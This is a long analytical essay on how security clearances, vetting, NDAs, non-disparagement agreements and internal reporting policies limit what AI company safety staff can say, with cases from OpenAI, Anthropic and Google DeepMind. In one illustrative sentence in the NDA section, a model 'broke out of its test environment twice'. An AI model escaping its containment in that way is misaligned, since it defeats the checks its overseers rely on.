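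The contract can also restrict what people publish. Frank Snepp, a CIA officer in Saigon, had agreed to publish nothing about the agency without its approval. In 1977 he published a book about the American withdrawal from Vietnam without submitting it for prepublication review, in which officials read a manuscript and remove classified material. The government did not claim that the book contained any classified information, but in *Snepp v. United States* (1980) the Supreme Court made him hand over all his earnings from it, with three justices dissenting. People with access to the most sensitive intelligence still have to submit what they write about it for review, even after they leave the job. This is a serious commitment for an AI researcher who expects to publish papers for decades.

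Losing a clearance is a lesser punishment than prison, but officials can impose it much more easily. If the job requires a clearance, the employee usually loses the job as well. Thomas Egan lost his job at a Navy submarine base after the Navy refused him a clearance because of his past convictions and drinking. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held, by five votes to three, that the board could not examine the Navy's reasons for the refusal. The board could review only matters such as whether the job required a clearance and whether the Navy had followed its procedures. Lower courts have applied the decision widely, although they sometimes hear claims that a revocation violated the Constitution.

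Cleared staff of an AI company would be employees of a private contractor, and such employees can usually get a hearing before an administrative judge if they lose their clearance. But the judge works for the Defense Department, and the hearing concerns whether the person is fit to hold a clearance. An employee who suspects she lost hers because of her dissent therefore has to prove it against officials who can cite some other guideline as the reason.

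J. Robert Oppenheimer's case shows how hard it can be to separate dissent from unreliability. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission revoked his clearance. The charges against him included old communist associations and, more unusually, his opposition to developing the hydrogen bomb. A review board found him loyal but voted two to one against him, and it called his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing. The commission based its own decision on his character and associations. The US government annulled that decision in December 2022, 55 years after his death.

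People can also lose their clearances without having objected to anything themselves. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to suspend the clearances of staff at SentinelOne, a cybersecurity company, because it employed Chris Krebs, a former official who had contradicted Trump's claims of fraud in the 2020 election. The company said the order affected fewer than ten people. An AI company that depended on classified contracts for its income would have more to lose, and its managers would have a reason to discourage all staff from publicly criticizing the government.

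The main safeguard against retaliation was introduced in 2012 by Presidential Policy Directive 19, in which President Obama forbade officials to revoke a clearance because its holder had made a protected disclosure through an approved route. Employees who exhausted their own agency's process could ask a panel of three inspectors general for a review. Congress put much of this into law in 2014. However, the statute does not give anyone the right to challenge the merits of a clearance decision in court, and as enacted it required reviewers to give "the utmost deference" to the agency's assessment of the threat.

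Figures on how often complainants win are scarce and discouraging. The Daily Beast reported in 2018 that an unfinished review by the intelligence community's inspector general had covered 190 complaints of reprisal at six agencies. The agencies had upheld one, after 742 days. The complaints concerned all kinds of reprisal, and some were surely weak. But in the 2010 survey of federal employees, more than a third of those who reported wrongdoing said they had suffered reprisal or been threatened with it. Even if most of them were mistaken, one success in 190 would be very low.

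### Does vetting find future disclosers?

The largest open study of people who betrayed a clearance comes from PERSEREC, which the Pentagon set up in 1986 after discovering that a Navy radioman, John Walker, had spied for the Soviet Union for about two decades. Herbig used its database of 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences between 1947 and 2015. Most had been convicted, but some died, fled or received immunity first. Researchers coded each case from press reports, court papers and books. About two thirds of the offenders held a clearance when they began.

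| Began | Offenders | Held a clearance | Held none | Unknown | Share with a clearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 68 | 51 | 12 | 5 | 75% |
| 1980–1989 | 74 | 50 | 21 | 3 | 68% |
| 1990–2015 | 67 | 37 | 29 | 1 | 55% |
| All | 209 | 138 | 62 | 9 | 66% |

Of the 62 who held no clearance, 21 worked with an accomplice who had access, and 12 relied on classified information they remembered or had kept from an earlier job. At least 150 of the 209 had therefore passed vetting at some point.

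People without clearances seldom get near classified information, so most people who betray it will have a clearance however good the vetting is. Offenders' clearances are therefore weaker evidence against vetting than they may seem. A fair test would compare cleared people with similar applicants whom adjudicators rejected, but nobody can run it because rejected applicants don't get access to the secrets. The 209 known offenders in nearly seven decades are few compared with the roughly four million Americans who hold clearances. The number may be small because vetting kept out many potential offenders, or because there were few to keep out.

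A check at the start of a career misses motives that develop later. Half of the offenders who began in 1990 or later were at least 40 when they started, compared with about a quarter of the earlier offenders. Benjamin Bishop, a retired Army officer working for the Pentagon as a contractor, was 59 when he met the Chinese graduate student to whom he passed secrets. Some offenders did plan ahead. Cuban intelligence recruited Marta Velazquez when she was a graduate student, and directed Kendall Myers to look for a job in Washington that would give him classified access.

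Continuous vetting is meant to notice such changes. To find out what to look for, *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) studied people who had removed defence information or other resources without permission. According to the Office of People Analytics, PERSEREC's parent body, the study collected information on 392 variables in 83 cases to find behaviour that came before the arrests. All 83 people had been convicted or had pleaded guilty. A sample like this can show that many offenders had debts or grievances, but it can't show how many of their colleagues had the same problems and took nothing.

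Leaks are a small part of this record. Herbig's database contains seven people prosecuted for leaking. All seven had held clearances, although John Kiriakou had left the CIA and relied on his memory. Leaks are much more common than prosecutions. Herbig notes that agencies referred 153 cases to the Justice Department between 2005 and 2009, and that investigators identified 14 suspects, none of whom was indicted. Evidence about leakers therefore comes from the few whom prosecutors chose to pursue.

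One of them, Shamai Leibowitz, was a contract linguist with a Top Secret clearance who gave a blogger transcripts of FBI wiretaps at the Israeli embassy. He told the judge that during his work "I came across information that troubled me very much". If that is true, a background check could not have revealed his motive, because it came from the classified material. An AI safety researcher who reads a disturbing incident report could be in the same position. Leibowitz's account deserves some caution because, as Herbig warns, offenders tend to describe their motives generously after arrest.

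Screening for conscience differs from screening for disloyalty. Herbig sorts motives into seven groups: money, divided loyalties, disgruntlement, ingratiation, coercion, thrills, and recognition or ego. Money was the main motive for 102 of the 209 people and divided loyalties for 52. None of the groups is specifically for people who believed the public needed to know. They would probably count as having divided loyalties, which Herbig defines as putting another country "or cause" before the United States. Divided loyalties became a more common motive after 1990, which she thinks may be partly because the study now includes leaks.

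Investigators can look for signs of disloyalty or greed, such as foreign bank accounts, unexplained money or a relative in a hostile government, but conscience leaves few traces, and adjudicators are unlikely to want to exclude people who have it. The Department of Energy's *Adjudicative Guidelines for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified Information* describes the holder's own integrity and self-discipline as the best protection for secrets. Screening out people with a strong concern for others because they are more likely to report wrongdoing would also exclude many who would refuse a bribe, and would deprive an AI company of the kind of person it needs for safety work.

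### Clearances and vetting at AI companies

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish how many of their staff hold clearances. Anthropic released models for classified networks in June 2025. Since 2024 it has also worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after US nuclear weapons, to test whether its models give away dangerous nuclear information. When OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon in early 2026, it said that cleared engineers would help the government use its models and that cleared safety and alignment researchers would stay involved. MediaPost's *Google, Microsoft, xAI To Send Models To U.S. Government For Security Review* notes that the full text of OpenAI's and Google's classified agreements is not public. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what OpenAI's cleared researchers are entitled to see.

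The companies have also hired people who know the clearance system well. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles that monitor its own staff. OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Anthropic told the newspaper that it runs strict personnel vetting and insider-risk monitoring. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026 up to mid-November, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024.

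AI companies have reason to worry about spies. Anthropic said in its share-offering filing that people had applied for jobs under false identities, and warned that foreign states could put pressure on staff after they join. But monitoring staff for unusual file searches or contact with outsiders will also pick up employees gathering evidence for a regulator, and monitoring alone can't show whether an employee is doing that or spying.

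The US government wants to help AI companies vet their staff. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump gave the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies 120 days to develop security partnerships with willing AI companies, and listed help with "personnel vetting" among the forms these could take. A week later the Commerce Department restricted access by nationality, regardless of what vetting would have found. It ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two newest models for all foreign nationals, and RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* quotes wording that expressly included "foreign national Anthropic employees". Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it cut off every customer. The company's foreign staff could not use the models for two and a half weeks, until the department withdrew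 the order on 30 June.

A third proposal would affect staff of every nationality. In August, Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) described a federal framework that would reportedly let the government hold new models in secure facilities for a 30-day review and limit access for the companies' own employees. If the limits applied to safety staff, they would lose access to a model in the weeks when their objections could still affect its release.

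The largest obstacle to requiring actual clearances is that so many staff are foreign-born. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) cites an estimate that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were born or educated abroad. Some have since become citizens, and others were already Americans but studied elsewhere, so a citizenship rule would exclude fewer than 70 percent, though still a great many. *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI's national security team has called for an "accelerated pathway to citizenship" for such workers.

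Counts of spies are only a rough guide to how much foreign birth affects the risk of spying. The Cato Institute's *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* identified 1,485 people who spied on government or private targets in the United States from 1990 to 2019, of whom 890 (60 percent) were foreign-born. *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (Herbig 2008) studied only US citizens, and Secrecy News reported from the study that 65 percent of American spies were native-born. Neither figure measures the risk that an AI researcher will spy. Spying is so rare that even if foreign-born researchers were several times as likely to do it as their colleagues, nearly everyone excluded by a rule against them would be harmless.

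Just Security proposes vetting staff in proportion to their access. Most would need only a check of their immigration status and of government watch lists. People who use unreleased models, or who test models for help with weapons or cyberattacks, would answer questions about their ties to certain countries. The few who could copy model weights or switch off safeguards would go through something close to a clearance, with a detailed questionnaire, continuous vetting and criteria taken from the 13 guidelines. This approach is more sensible than a ban. But testing models for dangerous abilities is safety work, so safety staff would face closer vetting than most of their colleagues. Chinese nationals might have to stop working on some weapons-related tests, because US arms-export rules generally deny them licences.

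California law complicates the plan, because an employer that pays an outside firm to investigate someone's background must disclose the nature of the inquiry, get written consent and let the person ask for a copy of the report. But a witness told the Senate that no company should show a counterintelligence assessment to the candidate. Just Security suggests that the government keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation. An employee could then lose access to the models, and in practice her job, for reasons that neither she nor her manager had seen. She would be in about as bad a position as Egan, and might also lack the protection of Directive 19, which covers access to classified information but not to a company's unreleased models.

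Staff on work visas also depend on the government, and could lose both their jobs and their right to live in the country. This gives them a strong reason to keep quiet, whether or not they hold a clearance. Anthropic warned in its filing that its public positions on AI safety could provoke "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel", according to Rahman (2026), in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*. The government approved 219 people for H-1B skilled-worker visas at Anthropic between fiscal years 2021 and 2026.

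### Compliance or access

Vetting itself probably wouldn't select a compliant workforce or drive safety staff away, although critics of wider clearances expect clearances to do both. The Manhattan Project vetted its scientists, and 70 of them signed Szilard's petition. All seven leakers in Herbig's database had passed vetting. Adjudicators' guidelines don't count moral concern against an applicant, and adjudicators have no good way to measure it.

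Selection would more likely happen before anyone applied for a clearance. A clearance requirement would exclude non-citizens, and people who object to military work or want to publish freely might not apply. Those who accepted would know that they could go to prison for a disclosure and that officials could end their careers without justifying the decision in court. That could discourage staff from speaking out without changing their opinions. No AI company has yet required clearances across its safety teams, so it is unknown how many safety researchers would leave.

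Supporters expect clearances to give trusted safety staff access they now lack, and for some work they are clearly right. A researcher without a clearance cannot check a model's answers against classified nuclear information or find out how a military customer uses the company's model on a classified network. If safety staff refuse clearances, the only people at the company who see that use will be the engineers and salespeople who serve the customer.

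A clearance makes a person eligible to see classified information, but need-to-know rules still apply, so a defence customer can clear ten safety researchers without showing them anything important. Researchers who do see something alarming cannot describe it to colleagues, managers or directors who lack clearances, which makes internal dissent, the usual first step, much harder. They would have to rely on the official routes for classified concerns.

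How well clearances work for safety therefore depends heavily on the contract. A company could insist that named safety researchers see how the customer uses its models and that at least some directors hold clearances too. It could also promise an equivalent job outside classified work to anyone who loses a clearance. *Egan* prevents courts from reviewing the merits of most revocations, but it does not require an AI company to dismiss the person.

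## Non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements

Most people at AI companies never hold a security clearance and will not be prosecuted for criticising their employer. Companies use contracts to restrict what staff say, and those who break them usually risk losing money rather than going to prison.

An NDA forbids revealing confidential information, while a non-disparagement agreement forbids criticizing the company. For example, an NDA would forbid a former evaluator from writing, "The new model broke out of its test environment twice in March," if the company had kept that fact private. It would allow her to write, "I no longer trust this company to put safety before its release dates," because that reveals no secret, but a non-disparagement agreement would forbid it. Truth is a defense against a defamation claim, but non-disparagement agreements usually cover true criticism too. News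 reports often call both kinds of contract NDAs, which makes it hard to tell what an employee has promised.

### How equity gives the contracts force

A company that sues over a critical interview has to show how much the interview harmed it, which is difficult, and the lawsuit draws more attention to the criticism. It avoids both problems if it can withhold the critic's equity without going to court.

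AI companies pay staff partly in equity, meaning shares or similar rights to part of the company's value. Equity "vests", or becomes the employee's, gradually. On a common American schedule, a quarter vests after one year and the rest in monthly instalments over the next three. Someone with a $2 million grant who leaves after 30 months would have $1.25 million vested and give up the other $750,000. Most employees assume that vested equity can't be taken away. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that a threat to take it back was "egregious and unusual", according to Business Insider.

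A private company can also make equity useless without taking it. Its shares do not trade on an exchange, so holders can usually sell only when the company arranges a sale to investors, called a tender offer, or approves a private buyer. A former employee whom the company leaves out of every tender offer may be unable to sell shares worth millions of dollars.

This power matters most shortly before a company offers its shares to the public. The equity may then be worth more than decades of an employee's pay, but she still cannot sell it freely. After the offering and any lock-up (a period, often six months, when insiders may not sell), she can sell without asking anyone. Some private companies also grant units that vest fully only after the company lists its shares, so whether a person who leaves early keeps them depends on the terms of the grant. An employee with doubts about safety may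 reasonably decide to say nothing for another year. Anthropic has filed for a share offering, so its staff could face this choice, although there is no public sign that the company has threatened anyone's equity.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance and safety at OpenAI for two years, specialising in forecasting. He resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. On 11 May he confirmed, in a comment on the forum LessWrong, that he had refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left. The equity he stood to lose made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. According to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, news outlets put the equity's value at $1.7 million to $2 million. Losing it would have left the family with roughly $300,000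 to $350,000.

Kelsey Piper of Vox published the terms on 17 May. She wrote that the exit agreement forbade former employees to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, in a passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity. A letter in the termination papers gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release if they wanted to keep their units, OpenAI's form of equity. They had already earned this equity and received nothing else for signing.

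Such terms appear to go back to 2017. They could stay hidden for so long because people who had signed could not warn colleagues about the terms they would face on leaving. Kokotajlo could speak about the agreement because he had not signed it, but the confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining still bound him, and he said he was "still not completely free to speak".

OpenAI contacted him within three hours of Piper's article. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity. He apologised for the clause and said that he "did not know this was happening and I should have". Vox then obtained internal documents that cast doubt on his claim not to have known. Gizmodo reports that they showed Altman and other senior executives had signed papers that put former employees' equity at risk. Altman had signed one of these, an incorporation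 document of 10 April 2023 for the company that held OpenAI's equity. It gave that company almost unlimited authority to take equity back from former employees or stop them selling it. The signature does not prove that Altman knew, because executives sign many documents they have not read closely, but it does make his ignorance harder to excuse.

In a memo to current and former staff, OpenAI said that it had never cancelled any vested units and never would. It dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, except where the company had also promised not to disparage them. A LessWrong post that AIWI cites estimated that more than 500 people may have signed, and only five have publicly confirmed their release. The others may have seen no reason to announce theirs.

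If OpenAI never took anyone's equity, the threat alone kept the terms secret for about seven years. No one can say how much safety criticism the terms also prevented, because some people who signed presumably had none to offer.

### The "Right to Warn" letter and what changed

On 4 June 2024, thirteen people published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees. The other two were Neel Nanda, who worked at Google DeepMind, and Ramana Kumar, who used to work there. Six signed anonymously, including all four current OpenAI employees. The law professor Lawrence Lessig represented the group without charge. Platformer later found that the letter lacked details a reader could check.

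The letter complained that confidentiality agreements prevented staff from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring them. It asked AI companies to accept four principles:

1. They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested equity.
2. They would set up an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
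3. They would support open criticism by current and former staff, who would still have to protect trade secrets.
4. They would not retaliate against people who made risk-related confidential information public after other processes had failed.

The first demand concerns non-disparagement, and OpenAI had already conceded most of it. The fourth goes much further, because it would sometimes let staff disclose information despite an NDA. The signatories accepted that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process if one existed, but wanted them to be free to go public until it did. OpenAI replied by praising "rigorous debate" and its own safety record, and a spokesperson pointed to an anonymous hotline the company had opened in April. Google did not respond to press inquiries.

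Anthropic had used similar terms in its standard severance agreements. In July 2024 its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on LessWrong that the company had been removing them since 1 June. He added that people who had signed could say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against anyone who raised safety concerns. That promise does not clearly cover other criticism, such as criticism of how the company treats its staff.

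These changes were voluntary. Lawfare, a legal publication, pointed out that OpenAI's promises did not change the law, so another AI company could still propose such terms. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, rates companies on whether they publicly state that their agreements cannot stop safety-related whistleblowing. In the January 2026 edition that AIWI describes, Anthropic scored 10 out of 10 and OpenAI and Google scored 7. Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers scored 0 because they had disclosed no such protection. A score of 0 does not prove that a company silences its staff, and Google's employees discovered later that year that a high score does not rule it out.

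OpenAI and Anthropic still hold staff to confidentiality. What has mostly gone from their standard terms is the ban on criticism.

### Laws that override the contracts

In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained about the agreements to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They alleged that OpenAI had required staff to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to waive the rewards the SEC pays to informants. Five senators then asked Altman to confirm that OpenAI had removed any terms that could penalise people for raising concerns. The SEC has not announced any action over the complaint.

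The complaint relied on a rule that limits what a company can enforce, even if its staff have signed an agreement. Two other laws matter to AI companies in the United States and Britain.

| Rule | What staff may do despite the contract | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 21F-17 (US, 2011) | Talk directly to SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law | Does not cover talking to the press or other agencies |
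| Defend Trade Secrets Act (US, 2016) | Give a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of law | Does not cover risks that are legal |
| Employment Rights Act 1996, section 43J (UK) | Make a protected disclosure | Does not cover other criticism |

A company can break Rule 21F-17 through wording alone. In 2015 the SEC fined the engineering contractor KBR $130,000 because it had made witnesses promise not to discuss internal investigations without its lawyers' approval. The SEC knew of no case in which the promise had silenced anyone or KBR had enforced it. The rule also covers privately held companies. In 2023 the SEC fined one of them, the energy company Monolith Resources, $225,000 over exit agreements that made staff give up whistleblower rewards. An AI researcher can use the rule if her employer has misled investors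 about a model's safety, but probably not if it has told them the truth about a reckless plan.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act lets an employee show evidence to a regulator or her own lawyer, even if it includes a trade secret. Employers must mention this immunity in new confidentiality contracts. If they don't, they can't recover extra damages or legal fees if they later sue that employee over a trade secret. The immunity applies to claims under trade-secret law, but doesn't explicitly cover claims for breaking an NDA. American courts often refuse to enforce contracts that stop people reporting crimes, but an employee who has to rely on that refusal is already involved in a lawsuit.

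Both American rules apply to possible violations of the law, but the thirteen signatories complained that governments did not yet regulate many of the risks that worried them. California's SB 53 and other AI laws fill part of this gap.

Britain's Section 43J is broader in one respect, because it covers disclosures about a likely danger to someone's health or safety even if nobody has broken a law. It makes any agreement between a worker and an employer void "in so far as" it tries to prevent a protected disclosure. For a disclosure about such a danger to be protected, the worker must reasonably believe that the information shows the danger and that disclosing it is in the public interest. The conditions are stricter for going to a newspaper than for going to the employer or a regulator.

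### The dispute at Google DeepMind

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind in London, worked on using AI to run electricity grids more efficiently. She resigned on 20 October 2026, after trying for about a year to change Google's policy from inside. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, notes that she was objecting to existing military contracts rather than acting on speculative fears about future AI.

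Liguori's contract barred her from ever criticising Google. She told the BBC she had decided to ignore the ban. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that she had always been ready to lose her job over her activism but was more afraid that Google would sue her. An NDA would have done little to stop her from making her main argument, because newspapers had already reported the contracts she opposed.

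Her departure prompted colleagues in Britain to look at what they had signed. The Washington Post revealed their dispute with Google on 3 November, after examining one contract and interviewing two employees. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) relays the Post's finding that the agreements bar staff from publicly criticising Google during their employment and indefinitely afterwards. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that many had signed as a condition of getting the job. OpenAI, by contrast, presented its terms when people left. The difference is important because new hires have little idea what they may one day want to criticise.

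Dozens of employees discussed the clause internally, and some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*. They asked Google to remove it from existing contracts. Google had recently changed its contracts for new hires so that the ban ends when they leave. An executive also told British staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticised it after leaving. A spokesperson said, "We've always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility." IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reports that existing contracts did not change. Google has not said how many people those contracts cover.

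Staff had reason to want more than Google's assurance, which covers only people who have left. An employee who criticises Google publicly while still working there remains in breach. A later executive could also take a different view. A British court might hold Google to its statement if a former employee had relied on it, but few would want to test this. Google could end the doubt with a written release like the one OpenAI sent its former employees in 2024. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* repeats one employee's remark to the Post that, if the clause was unenforceable, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people".

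Google could not enforce the clause in Britain against a protected disclosure, because section 43J makes the clause void to that extent. A researcher who told a regulator that a model was likely to help people make a dangerous pathogen would have a good case for protection. Someone who called Google's military work immoral would probably be expressing an opinion about lawful contracts, which section 43J does not protect. Her case would then depend on ordinary contract law, and the outcome is uncertain. British judges sometimes enforce promises of silence. In 2018 the Court of Appeal temporarily stopped *The Daily Telegraph* from publishing allegations covered by settlement agreements with five employees, and gave weight to the independent legal advice the employees had received. DeepMind's staff, however, signed when they were hired, with no dispute to settle, and a judge might well consider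 a lifetime ban excessive. Google would also have trouble proving its financial losses from one former engineer's criticism.

Companies sometimes act on such clauses. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, published a critical memoir in 2025, and Political Quarterly's *The Modern Memory Hole* describes the emergency gagging order that Meta, Facebook's parent company, sought against her. An arbitrator told her to stop promoting the book, though it stayed on sale. She still could not discuss her case when she gave the Orwell lecture in London in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Meta Whistleblower Wynn-Williams on UK NDA Ban* (2026), which summarises a *Guardian* report, says that she called for protection for AI insiders and a retrospective ban on NDAs. That week the prime minister, Andy Burnham, had promised to free victims of crime or workplace harassment from such agreements,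 but his proposal would not help an employee whose concern is an unsafe model.

### Do unenforceable contracts still silence people?

The DeepMind employees' suspicion about intimidation fits what researchers have found in other workplaces. After the #MeToo movement, California, Illinois and New Jersey restricted the use of NDAs to hide unlawful conduct at work, such as sexual harassment. *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022), the closest study of speech, compares reviews on Glassdoor, where people rate their employers anonymously, before and after these laws, using states without such laws as a baseline. Where the law had changed, average ratings fell by only a few percent, while reports of harassment rose by a larger proportion. Reviewers also became less likely to hide details about themselves.

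This suggests that NDAs had been suppressing complaints even on an anonymous website, where an employer would struggle to identify whom to sue. The effect on average ratings was small, but most reviewers have no scandal to reveal, so an average can hide a large effect on the few who do. The study is weaker evidence about disclosures by AI safety staff. A review takes ten minutes to write, and the reviewer may be one of thousands of employees, while a safety researcher who describes a failed test may be one of six people who knew about it. The laws also concerned clearly unlawful conduct and came when many people were already speaking out about harassment. The effect probably runs in the same direction for safety staff, but its size could be quite different.

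Starr, Prescott and Bishara (2020), in *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts*, tested more directly whether enforceability matters. They used a survey of about 11,500 American workers to study non-compete clauses, which forbid people to join a rival after leaving. Some states, including California, generally refuse to enforce these clauses. Workers who had signed one changed jobs less often, and were less likely to move to a competitor, whether or not their state would enforce it. They received about as many job offers as other workers. Many of those who turned down a competitor named the clause as a reason, and people who expected a lawsuit were more likely to name it.

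The survey cannot rule out that employers who use non-competes differ from other employers in ways that also keep people in their jobs, though the workers' own explanations make this less of a concern. The study is about changing jobs and does not directly examine warning the public. The finding that seems most likely to apply there too is that people obey a contract because they signed it and don't know whether a court would enforce it. Safety researchers may find it easier than most workers to consult a lawyer, and may feel a stronger duty to speak, but they often have far more money at stake.

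This is relevant to Google's assurance. If fear of a lawsuit keeps people quiet, a believable promise not to sue should help, though less so if the clause stays in the contract. Ette Media's *Public still unaware of Google’s complicity* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andreas Kirsch, who wrote in October that staff were scared to speak about AI safety and AI in warfare because of their contracts. Liguori told the same outlet that the real boundaries differ from the ones people perceive. She may well be right, but she found out by taking a risk most of her colleagues had avoided.

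### Would a narrower agreement protect secrets as well?

A company could drop its non-disparagement agreements and keep an NDA that covers only information whose release would do real damage. In principle, dropping them would expose no secrets, because all they forbid beyond an NDA is criticism based on opinion or public information.

A company might lose a little in practice by giving up a ban on criticism. A former employee who accuses it of recklessness will face questions from journalists, and she may reveal something confidential while trying to support her claim. The ban prevents that conversation. It is also easier to enforce than a confidentiality agreement, because the company does not have to explain in court which of her statements were secret and why. These advantages are real, but the ban also silences many people who would have kept every secret. False accusations are a separate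 problem, which defamation law already covers.

Narrowing the NDA itself is harder. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the 2024 letter, suggests a starting point in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. He separates trade secrets from the much larger category of confidential information. Trade secrets would help another organisation copy a system and take away the company's competitive advantage. Confidential information is anything the company has not made public, including internal discussions and safety measures that give it no advantage over rivals. An NDA confined to trade secrets would let a former employee say that managers had skipped a test, but would still forbid her to explain how the model works.

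Saunders's distinction is too narrow on its own, because attack methods and customers' data need protection even when they are not trade secrets. A better agreement would also cover information that could help someone cause serious harm and private information about customers and colleagues, and it would state that staff may speak to regulators. Such an agreement might protect important secrets better than a broad one, because staff who must treat routine information and model weights as equally confidential get little guidance about which matters more.

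There is little direct evidence of how these agreements affect leaks, and no AI company has published how many it had before and after changing its terms. AIWI found sixteen cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders at AI and technology companies raised concerns anonymously through journalists. Six involved OpenAI, which had dropped its ban on criticism, and five involved xAI, which had disclosed no exception for safety concerns. AIWI selected these cases from public reports, so they cannot show which terms work better. But they do show that confidentiality agreements have not stopped people from talking to reporters, and that some prefer to stay anonymous, which makes their claims harder for readers to judge.

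The main risk of a narrow agreement is that an employee misjudges what is harmless. A test result that looks like a simple warning to her might tell an expert how to get past a safeguard. A company could reduce this risk without vetting criticism of itself by paying an independent lawyer and a technical adviser, both bound to confidentiality, to check her statement for dangerous details before she publishes it.

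## Raising objections inside the company

Most people who object to something at work raise it internally before going outside the organisation. Three quarters of the whistleblowers who earned SEC awards had gone to their employer first, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). An AI company therefore usually has a chance to address a concern before anyone discloses it externally. The leading companies have written procedures for raising concerns, but these are of limited use if the people who receive the concerns can't act on them.

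### What AI companies promise

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024 and replaced it with a much longer one on 12 January 2026. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) has separate procedures for misconduct and for AI safety concerns. Misconduct means breaking a law, regulation or company policy, or endangering health and safety at work. An AI safety concern is a good-faith worry that OpenAI's models or products could harm customers, other people or society.

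OpenAI staff can report misconduct to a manager, HR, the legal, compliance or security teams, or an anonymous hotline called the Integrity Line. The company aims to acknowledge the report within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest and then usually gives a credible allegation to an investigator, who collects documents and interviews people. The person who made the report should get an update within 30 days. If the complaint was about retaliation or harassment, the company may check on them again about a month after closing the case.

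OpenAI has a lighter process for safety concerns. It prefers that staff raise them in ordinary research and launch discussions, but staff can also take them to the compliance team or the hotline. The compliance team consults experts and tries to establish whether "the right decision makers" had enough information. It can refer the matter to senior leaders, an internal safety advisory group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation. It promises to tell the employee when the review ends, but sets no deadline.

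The review therefore looks mainly at how the company made a decision, and much less at whether the decision was right. A researcher who thinks a model's safeguards are too weak for release might learn only that the proper people had considered the matter. This is partly defensible, because safety judgements are often disputed and a compliance officer cannot settle them. The lack of a deadline is harder to defend, because the model could be on sale before the review ends.

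The line between the two procedures is also unclear. OpenAI lists failure to comply with its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous model abilities, as a safety concern, but counts intentional violations of its safety policies as misconduct. An employee who discovers a skipped test may not know whether managers skipped it on purpose, yet that could determine whether anyone formally investigates. Misconduct also includes leaking to the media, so the teams that receive objections also receive reports about people who leak.

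AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls this the most comprehensive policy from any leading AI company. AIWI had made 13 recommendations about the old version and found that the new one at least partly addressed eight, though OpenAI said it had begun the revision before it received them. The policy still does not explain how independent the compliance team is from executives and lawyers, and it gives people who disagree with an outcome no appeal and no direct route to the board's safety committee. AIWI also doubts that staff could enforce the promise of no retaliation beyond what the law already guarantees. Most American technology workers are employed "at will", so their employer can generally dismiss them without giving a reason.

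In December 2025, Anthropic published a narrower policy for reporting suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards that more capable models require. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who at the time was the co-founder Jared Kaplan, or to the company's president if they are about him. Staff can report anonymously. The officer is senior enough to act on a report, but he may also be judging decisions he helped to make. According to AIWI, Anthropic was the first leading AI company to promise publicly that it would monitor how well its reporting system works. Anthropic had not published its policies for other kinds of complaint.

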